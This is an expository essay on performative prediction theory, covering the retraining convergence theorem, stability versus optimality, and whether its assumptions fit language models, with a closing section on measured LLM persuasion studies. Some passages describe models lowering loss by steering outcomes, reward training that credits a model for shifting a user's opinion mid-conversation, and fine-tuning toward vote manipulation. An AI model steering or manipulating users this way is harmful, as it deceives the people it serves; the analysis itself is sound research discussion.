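# Whether the assumptions of performative prediction hold for highly influential AI systems

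## The theory and the assumptions it rests on

Performative prediction is the branch of learning theory that studies predictive models whose deployment changes the data later used to judge them. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action, as saying "I apologize" is itself an apology. Predictions can likewise affect what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it until it becomes congested. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses both as running examples, along with school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend money on those pupils to try to prevent it.

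Most of machine learning treats the source of the data as fixed, even when a model's predictions change it. The central theorem of performative prediction, a theory that dates from 2020, is that a developer who keeps retraining a model on the data it has influenced will end up with a model that no longer needs retraining, provided three conditions hold. People's reaction to a change of model must be small, the reaction must follow one fixed rule, and the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) must have a certain curved shape. One can at least write down what these conditions require of a credit-scoring model with ten inputs. It is much less clear what they require of a language model that influences what a large public believes and does, or whether such a model could meet them.

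### Predictions that change their own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that disturbed the outcome being forecast. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey *Performative Prediction*, he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. A forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and publish a corrected figure, but the public then reacts to that figure, which needs correcting in turn. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, identify this infinite regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public prediction might be impossible.

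Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let the response function R(p) be the event's probability once people have heard p. A forecast is self-consistent if p = R(p), so that it is still correct after publication. The 1954 result is that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the event's probability jump.

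When the prediction is a single number, the proof needs only school calculus. R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so the gap R(p) − p is zero or higher at p = 0 and zero or lower at p = 1. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore equal zero for some p. Suppose R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 20% gives the event a 30% chance, announcing 30% gives it 35%, and announcing 35% gives it 37.5%. The regress never ends, but its steps shrink and the values converge to 40%, which is self-consistent because announcing 40% gives the event a 40% chance.

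The result shows only that a self-consistent forecast exists, and there may be several. If a respected forecaster puts a bank's chance of failure at 5%, depositors may stay calm and 5% may be right, while an announcement of 90% may start a run and also be right. Accuracy is then no basis for choosing between the two forecasts. The result also relies on continuity, which can fail, for instance where an agency steps in whenever the announced risk reaches one half. There may then be no self-consistent forecast. Finally, the result does not extend easily to forecasts that draw on rich data. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

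### From a single forecast to a model

A machine-learning model makes a prediction for each person or case, and its influence is the combined effect of those predictions. It has a vector of parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, instead of the single number p. A data point z usually consists of features x (such as an applicant's income and credit lines) and an outcome y (for example, whether she defaulted). The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over one fixed distribution of data.

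Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper that founded the field, *Performative Prediction*, replaced that fixed distribution with a distribution map D(θ), the rule that gives the distribution of data resulting from the deployment of model θ. Features and outcomes may both move. Applicants may rearrange their credit lines to please the model, and they may default more often because of the interest rate it led the bank to charge. The model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

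PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears in both the loss and the data distribution, a model can be good in two senses. A performatively optimal model θ_O has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model θ_S has the lowest expected loss on the distribution its own deployment produces, when that distribution is held fixed at D(θ_S) and all models are compared on it. Stability is a weaker version of the self-consistent forecast, for models that have limited parameters and cannot be right about everyone.

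The stable model and the optimal model can differ, as a small example in the 2020 paper shows. A coin carries a visible mark X, equal to +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% heads for a coin marked +1, and such coins land heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coins land heads about 77% of the time. The optimal model's predictions are further from the actual frequencies, yet its loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme predictions make the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. The literature calls this way of lowering the loss steering, as opposed to learning.

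A developer can check whether a model is stable using existing data, by fitting the best model to present conditions and comparing it with the one in use. Optimality is harder to certify, because existing data do not show how people would respond to a model that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

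### The convergence theorem

Repeated retraining is what many organisations do anyway when their data drift. They fit a new model to the data the last one produced, deploy it, and start again:

θ(k+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(k)).

Stable models are exactly the models that this procedure returns unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it finds one under conditions on three quantities.

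The first is the sensitivity ε. For any two models θ and φ, the distributions D(θ) and D(φ) must lie no further apart than ε|θ − φ|, where |θ − φ| is the ordinary distance between the parameter vectors. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance: if each distribution is a heap of earth, it is the least average distance one must carry the earth to turn one heap into the other. The second quantity, γ, is the strong convexity of the loss. Seen as a function of θ, the loss must curve upward everywhere at least as sharply as the bowl (γ/2)|θ|². The third is the smoothness β. If a data point moves from z to z′, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ may change by at most β|z − z′|. (The original statement bounds the change of the gradient as θ moves as well, but the proof for full retraining does not use that half.)

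The theorem concerns the ratio ρ = εβ/γ, the feedback strength. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θ_S, and from any starting point

|θ(k) − θ_S| ≤ ρᵏ |θ(0) − θ_S|.

Each round multiplies the error by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.5, seven rounds bring the error below 1% of its initial size. Guaranteeing the same reduction takes 44 rounds with ρ = 0.9 and 459 with ρ = 0.99. If a system takes months to retrain, a guarantee that requires 459 rounds is of little practical use.

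The short proof shows what each condition is for. Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data D(θ), so that one round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Suppose a developer deploys and retrains each of two models, θ and φ. The aim is to show that their successors, G(θ) and G(φ), are closer together than θ and φ.

Sensitivity enters first: the two deployments produce distributions at most ε|θ − φ| apart.

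Smoothness then limits how much this difference in the data can change the gradient. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, if a function changes by at most β for each unit that z moves, its averages under two distributions differ by at most β times the Wasserstein distance between them. Here the function is the gradient at the model G(φ). Its average over D(φ) is zero because G(φ) is the minimum for those data. (If the minimum lies on the edge of the permitted range, an inequality serves the same purpose.) Its average over D(θ) therefore has length at most εβ|θ − φ|.

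Strong convexity converts the small gradient back into a small distance. For the data D(θ) the minimum is at G(θ), and in a bowl of curvature γ the gradient at any other point is at least γ times the distance to the bottom. Hence γ|G(φ) − G(θ)| ≤ εβ|θ − φ|, and division by γ gives

|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ ρ|θ − φ|.

This step would fail if the loss were flat around its minimum, because the gradient could then be tiny even far from the minimum, and a slight shift in the data could move the best fit across the whole parameter space.

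The last step is Banach's fixed-point theorem. A map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to that point from any start. The theorem concerns repeated use of *one* map, so G must be the same in every round. This requires the third assumption, which is the easiest to overlook: D must also stay the same. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the basic framework as having no memory, which means that people react to each model as though it were the first they had met.

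The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution and finds the exact minimum. For finite samples, the 2020 paper requires ρ below one half and a number of fresh data points per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, and it guarantees only that the result comes within a chosen radius of the stable model. Later work showed that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a little after each sample, needs considerably fewer data points while keeping the condition ρ < 1.

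Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, write that strong convexity and weak influence both severely limit the settings in which the theorem applies. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if strong convexity, smoothness or the bound on ε is dropped, retraining never settles on some problems. On a particular problem, however, the conditions can be stricter than necessary. The same team simulated a bank that repeatedly refits a credit model to 18,357 loan applicants, who adjust three of their ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε, as the theory predicts. But when they replaced full retraining with single gradient steps, the procedure still converged for small ε, even though every ε they tried was above the cutoff in their theorem for gradient steps. The applicants' financial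 records were real, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants react, so the experiment tests the mathematics and gives no evidence on how sensitive actual borrowers are.

### A worked example

*Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a tutorial by Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), uses the simplest example that shows both behaviours. The model is a single number θ, which is its guess for every data point z. The data have mean μ + εθ and a spread that does not depend on θ. The loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², and its gradient is θ − z. A one-unit change in either θ or z changes the gradient by one unit, so γ = β = 1 and the feedback strength ρ equals ε.

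The best guess under squared error is the mean, so each round of retraining sets

θ(k+1) = μ + εθ(k).

A stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ_S = μ/(1 − ε). Subtracting this equation from the update rule shows that each round multiplies the distance to θ_S by exactly ε, so the theorem's bound is tight here. With μ = 1 and a first model of 0, retraining produces the following values.

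| Round | Model, ε = 0.5 | Distance from stable model (2) | Model, ε = 1.2 | Distance from stable model (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 3.64 | 8.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 5.368 | 10.368 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | 7.442 | 12.442 |

At ε = 0.5, the data still move after each retraining, but the gap between the data and the model halves each time. At ε = 1.2, each correction moves the data further than it moves the model, so the gap grows. A stable model still exists, at −5, but retraining cannot reach it from any other starting point. A developer who starts slightly above or below −5 moves further away with each round. The response is continuous, as an existence result like that of 1954 requires, but such a result does not help a developer find the fixed point by retraining.

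Sensitivity measures the size of people's response to a prediction but not its direction, so the theorem treats self-defeating predictions the same way as self-fulfilling ones. If people move away from the prediction, so that the mean is 1 − 0.5θ, successive models predict 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, alternating above and below 0.67 as they settle near it.

### How good is a stable model?

Convergence would be poor comfort if the stable model were a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also bounded its distance from the optimum. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

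|θ_O − θ_S| ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ, where d is the distance between the stable model θ_S and the optimal model, follows from three facts. On its own data, θ_S minimizes a γ-strongly convex loss, so the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Evaluating the optimal model on the stable model's data instead of its own changes its loss by at most Lεd. By definition, the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Together, these give (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, which rearranges to the bound. The argument requires that a stable model exists, but not that ρ is below 1.

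L may be so large that the distance bound carries no information. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. Every data point z equals εθ, the loss is −θz + ½θ², and θ ranges from −1 to 1. Then γ = β = 1, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by ε. For ε = 0.75, the models converge to the unique stable point, 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends of the range. The distance bound is 1.5, and since every permitted model is within 1 of the stable point, the bound rules none of them out.

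The same reversal happens in this family whenever ρ lies between ½ and 1. Miller and colleagues showed that when ρ is below ½ and the distribution map meets a further regularity condition, the performative risk is convex, with curvature of at least γ − 2εβ. A developer can then search for the optimum directly. So ρ < 1 guarantees that retraining has a stable point, but it does not in general guarantee that the model at that point is a good one.

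In the worked example, stable and optimal models happen to coincide. Deploying a model there shifts the mean of the data but not its spread, so no model can make the data easier to predict.

### Three training loops for a language model

The definitions are abstract enough to fit almost any learning system, but a system can fit them without the theorem applying to it. A language model involves at least three feedback loops.

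| Loop | Parameters θ | A data point z | Loss | What deployment can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on text that earlier models influenced | The network's weights | A passage and the token (word or word fragment) that comes next | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token | What people and machines write afterwards |
| Training on user feedback | The weights, as a policy for replying | A prompt, a reply and the user's rating | Minus the rating, or a substitute for it | Which replies occur, what users ask for and what they approve of |
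| Scoring forecasts against later outcomes | The weights, which fix the probability announced for each question | A question and how it turned out | A proper scoring rule, such as the squared gap between probability and outcome | The outcomes |

The first loop is the closest to the theorem's procedure, repeated retraining. Between releases, a developer gathers new text, some of it written by the previous model and some by people who had read its output, and trains a successor on it. The text is fixed during training, so training doesn't account for how the successor's own release will change what is written afterwards. A stable model here would be the best available predictor of the text written in a world that uses it, but its influence on that world could still be bad, and its statements could be false.

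Hardt and Mendler-Dünner classify this loop as a data feedback loop. They report a 2023 result by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining generative models on their own output converges if the generated share of the training data is small enough. That condition plays much the same role as a small ε. The 2020 theorem describes the loop only in outline. Training sets accumulate text from the eras of several models, so the data depend on more than the latest release. The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its weights. A successor may also have more weights than its predecessor, and then the distance |θ − φ| is undefined without another way to compare the two.

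User feedback is a mixed case. A developer may log conversations and ratings under the deployed model, fit a new model to that log, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues sketch this reading in their closing discussion. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the policy determines which situations and actions appear in the data, and repeated retraining becomes a form of off-policy learning, where the learner finds the best policy for a batch that an earlier policy collected. Even then, "minus the rating" on a fixed log is the same for every θ, which leaves nothing to minimise, so the developer needs a substitute loss that depends on θ, such as a penalty for giving low probability to replies that users rated well.

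More often the model learns from ratings of the replies it is producing at the time, and this is a different procedure. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic write the gradient of the performative risk as a sum of two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)],

where z comes from D(θ) and p_θ(z) is the probability of z under D(θ). Retraining uses only the first part, the improvement in fit with the data held still. The second part is the improvement that comes from making low-loss data more likely. When the loss is minus the rating, the first part vanishes and the second is all there is. It is also what the standard policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning estimate by trial and error, over whatever stretch of interaction the reward covers. If the rating comes at the end of a long conversation, a change that the model brought about in the user's opinion along the way counts towards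 its reward like anything else. Such training aims at a performatively optimal model, and the convergence theorem for stable models does not describe it.

The theories of 2020 and 1954 both apply to forecasts. Suppose the model is just the announced probability p for one recurring question, scored by the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Retraining replaces p with R(p), the frequency of the event after p was announced. Here β and γ both equal 2, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of y is the difference between their probabilities that y = 1, so ρ is the steepest slope of R. If R is continuous, a self-consistent forecast exists. If ρ is less than 1, there is only one such forecast, and repeatedly refitting to outcomes will find it. In the earlier example, R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so ρ = 0.5.

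A language model that answers thousands of questions with one set of weights fits the theory much less neatly, but how its developer trains it still determines whether the theorem could apply. If she scores it on events that were over before it made its forecasts, ε is zero and the problem is ordinary supervised learning; in Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the predictions are private. If she publishes its forecasts, waits, and refits the model to the archive of resolved questions, this is repeated retraining, and the theorem applies as far as its conditions hold. If she instead rewards the model for the scores its own published forecasts earn, she is minimising performative risk. A proper scoring rule then no longer guarantees honest probabilities, because that guarantee holds only if the report does not affect the outcome.

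## What small sensitivity would mean for a language model

The convergence theorem requires the sensitivity ε, the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, to be below γ/β. One could estimate ε for a credit model with ten inputs. If raising the weight on open credit lines by 0.1 leads applicants to close 0.2 lines each on average, ε is at least 2.

For a language model, both parts of this rate are hard to interpret. Measuring how far the data move requires a distance between texts. If that distance counts changed words, "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" are close together, although readers would act very differently on them. The change in the model combines changes to billions of weights. Adding 0.001 to each of ten billion weights moves the model a distance of 100, while adding it to a single weight moves the model 0.001, but the developer can't tell from either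 distance how differently the model will behave. She also observes D only at the few models she has released.

### Level and slope

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast and a 90% chance if somebody does, whatever the forecast's value, perhaps because of the publicity alone. Then R(p) = 0.9 for every p. The forecaster has a large influence on the event, but R has slope zero, so ε is also zero. Retraining reaches the self-consistent forecast of 90% in one round.

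High influence does not by itself violate the assumption that sensitivity is small. Suppose an assistant leads half its users to stop posting questions on public forums. If every version the developer might release has this same effect, it cancels out when we compare D(θ) with D(φ) and adds nothing to ε. The world's text changes a great deal, but only once, and the next model can learn from the new text as it would from any fixed dataset.

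Even a weak influence can violate the small-sensitivity condition. Let R(p) be 48% for forecasts up to 49% and 52% for forecasts of 51% or more, with a straight line in between. No forecast moves the event's chance more than two points away from 50%, but the line in the middle has slope 2, so under squared error ρ = 2 and the theorem does not apply. The self-consistent forecasts are 48%, 50% and 52%. A forecaster who starts at 49.5% moves to 49% and then to 48%, and one who starts at 50.5% ends at 52%. The result of retraining therefore depends on the starting forecast, though this matters little here because the two possible endpoints are only four points apart.

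*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures a firm's influence by how far it could move people's data from their present state, without dividing by the change in the model. For each action the firm could take, such as deploying a new predictor, this distance is averaged over all participants. The firm's performative power, P, is the largest such average. The paper proves that a firm which trains on existing data ends up with a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest achievable, where L is again the most that the loss changes per unit of change in a data point. The proof puts no limit on the slope of the response. Even if a steep but small response keeps retraining from converging, it can reduce the developer's accuracy only slightly.

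The words "present state" make the definition of performative power ambiguous too. If the present state is the world before the assistant's release, P includes the collapse of the forums. If some version is already in use, P is zero, because switching to another version would change nothing. P also measures changes in individuals, whereas the Wasserstein distance compares whole populations. Suppose an update moves a thousand users from left to right and another thousand from right to left. The overall distribution of opinions stays the same, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, but P counts all two thousand changes.

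### Why distance between weights is the wrong yardstick

Consider a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = a·relu(bx), where relu(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart as parameter vectors, but no user could distinguish them because both give f(x) = relu(x).

Adding 0.01 to b changes the output for positive x from x to 1.01x if the weights start at (1, 1), and to 1.1x if they start at (10, 0.1). The second change is ten times as large. If people react in proportion to the output, the data also move ten times as far. Starting from (1000, 0.001), both move a thousand times as far as from (1, 1). Unless the developer caps the weights, no finite ε holds for every setting of the weights, however weakly people respond.

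The same is true of large networks. The attention layers of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, multiply pairs of weight matrices together, and a developer can often scale up one matrix in a pair and scale down the other without changing any output. The value of ε then depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the developer uses.

An ordinary change of units does not cause this problem. If the developer multiplies every parameter by ten, ε and β both fall to a tenth and γ falls to a hundredth, so the feedback strength ρ = εβ/γ stays the same. Rescaling inside a network is different because it stretches one weight while shrinking another. The function is the same everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the loss is flat along it and there is no curvature γ to offset the larger ε.

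### Other distances

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures the distance between two models by their predictions rather than their parameters, because people react to a deployed model's predictions, however its parameters produced them. The distance is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, averaged over inputs drawn from the data as they were before any deployment. By this measure, the distance between the two settings of the small network is zero. But two models that differ only on rare inputs are also close by this measure, and people may respond most strongly to the predictions on those inputs. One example is a question about the safety of a particular bank, which is rare on most days.

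This change in how distance is measured also restricts the data. Mofakhami and colleagues replace the Wasserstein distance with the χ² divergence, which squares the difference between two probability densities at each data point, divides by one of the densities and adds up the results. The divergence is infinite if one model's deployment produces data that the other's never would. They accept this restriction to get a convergence theorem that does not need convexity in the weights. The restriction may be serious for language, since a new release could start people using a phrase that nobody would otherwise have written.

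A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies, so one can also compare two models by the total variation between their output distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Small differences accumulate over a long reply. If two models' next-token distributions never differ by more than 0.002 in total variation, their distributions over 500-token replies can still differ by as much as 0.63.

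Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure changes in the data by total variation and leave the distance between predictors unspecified. They study prediction sets, which are meant to contain the true answer with a stated probability, and total variation limits how much any such probability can change. It does not measure how far the data move. If a thousand borrowers each owe exactly $500 and every debt grows by one cent, the Wasserstein distance is one cent, while the total variation is 1, its maximum value.

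Finally, one can compare the decisions that people or machines make based on the output. If two models phrase everything differently but every doctor would prescribe the same drug with either one, the distance between the models is zero. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and another gives it 49.9%, their output distributions are almost identical, but a program that always takes the more likely answer decides differently with each.

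A developer cannot choose a distance between models just because it makes ε smallest. The convergence proof uses strong convexity to turn a small gradient into a small distance between models, and the definition of ε must use that same distance. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, so Mofakhami and colleagues can base a theorem on distance between predictions. Decisions are closest to what people respond to, but the distance between yes-or-no decisions has no curvature, so the proof cannot use it.

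### Two factors of ε

The yardsticks fit together if one splits the path from weights to data in two:

ε ≤ (output change per unit of weight change) × (human response per unit of output change).

In the small network, if people's response is 0.05 for each unit of output and only b changes, the sensitivity is 0.05 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). People are equally responsive in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the network. Multiplying the two worst cases can overstate ε, because they may not occur together. For example, the weights that change a model's output most might govern how it formats computer code, and code formatting changes few people's political opinions.

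The developer can study the output factor on her own machines, but the human factor requires experiments on people. To estimate a slope, the experimenter has to assign people to different versions of the model and relate the difference in their responses to the difference between the versions. Comparing people who talked to a model with people who did not, as a persuasion study might, measures a level of influence instead.

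Data that the model does not affect reduce the feedback further. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) considers the case where a share α of the data comes from a source that the deployed model does not affect, and the rest comes from D(θ). Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ. Suppose that ρ would be 2 if the model influenced all the text in its training set. If 60% of the text would have been the same whichever version the developer had released, the bound is 0.8 and the distance shrinks. If that share falls to 40%, the bound is 1.2 and no longer guarantees that the distance shrinks. A developer could therefore lose the guarantee because more of the world's writing comes to depend on her model, even if individual readers respond no more strongly than before.

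### Where a small change causes a jump

Both factors assume that small changes have small effects, but many language systems contain a step where this fails. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the most probable token. Moving the probability of "yes" from 49.9% to 50.1% then turns a certain "no" into a certain "yes", and the rest of the reply is conditioned on the changed word. If the model instead sampled its answer from the probabilities, the same update would change one answer in 500. Agents that call tools have similar steps, since an agent either sends a payment or does not.

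Hardt and colleagues analyse a jump of this kind on platforms that recommend content. The platform computes a continuous score for each item and shows the two highest-scoring items in order. If their scores are close, a slight adjustment swaps them, and what viewers consume changes by the full effect of appearing in the top position. An adjustment no larger than the biggest gap between any viewer's top two scores can make the swap for every viewer at once. As that gap shrinks towards zero, so does the change needed in the model, but the effect on viewers stays the same, so the ratio of effect to change has no upper limit.

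Thresholds make a model's effects jump even where its output is continuous, because people act when a score crosses the threshold. In the hospital programme evaluated in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted the care team when the score reached 65.

Wisconsin's public schools provide a case with measured outcomes. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, which used more than 40 features of each middle-school pupil to predict high school graduation. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data. The state retrained the system each year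 by fitting new models to the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew.

Each pupil received an estimated probability of graduating on time, with an error band of about 0.03 on either side. The label was high risk if the whole band lay below 0.785, low risk if it lay above, and moderate risk if it straddled that cutoff. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. A high-risk label was therefore supposed to be self-defeating, because it would bring the pupil enough help to graduate.

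To test whether the label affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of each boundary, whose scores were almost equal but whose labels differed. On-time graduation was an estimated 4.8 percentage points higher for pupils labelled high risk than for those labelled moderate (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and 2.2 points higher for those labelled moderate than for those labelled low (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that the label changed graduation rates.

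Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as empirical evidence of a discontinuous jump in graduation, which is more than these estimates support. But the case shows why the two factors need separate treatment. The output factor is unlimited at the cutoff, where a tiny change in score flips the label, but the human factor may be close to zero, since a label that nobody acts on doesn't change the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools received no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did in response.

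### How a varied population smooths the jumps

The jump in Wisconsin also differs from the discontinuity that would break the theorem. Under one fixed model, the chance of graduating may jump between pupils just above the cutoff and pupils just below it. The theorem concerns how the whole population's data change from one model to another. If pupils' scores are spread out, a slight change to the model moves only a few pupils across the cutoff, so the population's data barely change.

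In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, the sensitivity ε can be calculated. A bank lends to applicants whose credit score X is at least θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of repaying by λ, the treatment effect, but doesn't change their score. When the bank moves its cutoff from θ to θ′, this affects only applicants with scores between the two. If the density of scores is at most B everywhere, these applicants make up at most B|θ − θ′| of the population, so the total variation between the distributions under the two cutoffs is at most λB|θ − θ′|. Hence ε = λB, the treatment effect times the bound on the density of applicants near the cutoff.

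With λ = 0.2 and B = 3, ε is 0.6. Moving the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.62 affects at most 6% of applicants and changes the outcome for at most 1.2%. Each affected applicant's chance of repaying still changes by 20 percentage points.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of ε for Wisconsin. About 6% of pupils received the moderate label, which covered a band of scores 0.06 wide, so the average density in the band was about 1. If the density at the two boundaries was the same, lowering every score by 0.01 would have moved roughly 1% of pupils across each. With the estimated effects of 4.8 and 2.2 points, ε is about 0.07, and even with the upper ends of both confidence intervals it is only about 0.19. On these numbers the school system looks continuous and only mildly sensitive, although Farina and Perdomo use it to illustrate a discontinuous distribution map.

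Smoothing makes ε finite but not necessarily small. With the same treatment effect of 0.2 and a density of 10 near the cutoff, ε would be 2. If a group of applicants have exactly the same score, B is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

Whether people bunch at a cutoff is partly an empirical question. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that perfectly informed people who maximise their own benefit would bunch, because anyone who changes their features changes them just enough to reach the cutoff. Differences in how difficult people find the change do not prevent bunching, because they affect who moves but not where they stop.

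The evidence they collect mostly goes against bunching. Credit scores in a 2003 dataset show no visible jump at 620, then a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, though lenders may also have used other criteria. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it guessed that they were high earners. Responses varied widely, even among participants who could see its formula. New York's high-school exit exams are the exception. Scores bunched just above the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own pupils' grades, and the bunching disappeared after grading reforms. Bunching seems to need people who know the rule and can control the result precisely, as those teachers could.

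For a language model, the counterpart of an applicant near the cutoff is a prompt on which two answers are almost tied. If a million users ask a million different questions and an update flips the answer to one question in a thousand, about a thousand users get a different answer. If they all ask the same question and the model decodes greedily, the update changes the answer for all of them or for none. Random sampling of replies would smooth this jump, and so would readers who react unpredictably. But when a single agent makes one large decision, or one agency acts on a published forecast, there is no population to average over. Farina and Perdomo recall the extreme case, in which the outcome is 1 if the model's guess is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the guess is as wrong as possible in every round.

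### Why the bound must cover every permitted model

The bound ε must hold for all pairs of permitted models, including models that nobody has deployed, because the proof has to cover any model that retraining might produce. Each retrained model depends on the data, so the developer does not know in advance which models retraining will pass through. If two models on that path are close together but produce very different data, the step between them may not shrink the error.

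Measurements on actual releases therefore cannot establish the assumption. Dividing the distance between the data that two versions produced by the distance between the models gives only a lower bound on ε. Even if past updates had little effect on people, a different update could have a large one. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about performative power. The measured effect of one action shows that the firm has at least that much power, but another action could have a larger effect.

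In the classical set-up, the permitted models are all settings of a neural network's weights, including those a developer could reach by fine-tuning the network, or training it further on a narrower goal, such as changing people's votes. Suppose this fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2, and the share of users who change their vote rises from 1% to 21%. Then ε is at least 0.1 per unit of distance in the weights, even if no ordinary release affects votes. This minimum is higher if a smaller change in the weights would have the same effect. A developer can try to exclude such models by shrinking the permitted set, for example to models close to the present one or models that pass a test for manipulation. The developer must then search for the best fit only within that set, and the bound must hold for every model in it, including any manipulative models that passed the test.

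Personalisation makes the remaining set harder to control. Hardt and colleagues modelled people who change their features to get a favourable decision from a firm. Each person has a limit, because they won't put more effort into changing than the service is worth to them over the alternatives. The paper showed that the firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, since a single rule generally cannot push everyone to their limit. A language model already writes a separate reply to each user. Nothing guarantees a similar limit on persuasion, because a user may change an opinion in conversation without weighing the effort involved.

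## How strongly language models have been measured to move beliefs and actions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran several very large experiments on how persuasive language models are. Most compared people a model tried to persuade with people it didn't, so they measured how much a model influences people, not how much that influence changes when the model changes. Some also randomly assigned people to different models, prompts or training methods, and those comparisons provide evidence about ε.

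### What one conversation does to an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

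*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. It had the same lead author as the previous study and a partly different team. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for untrained members of the public.

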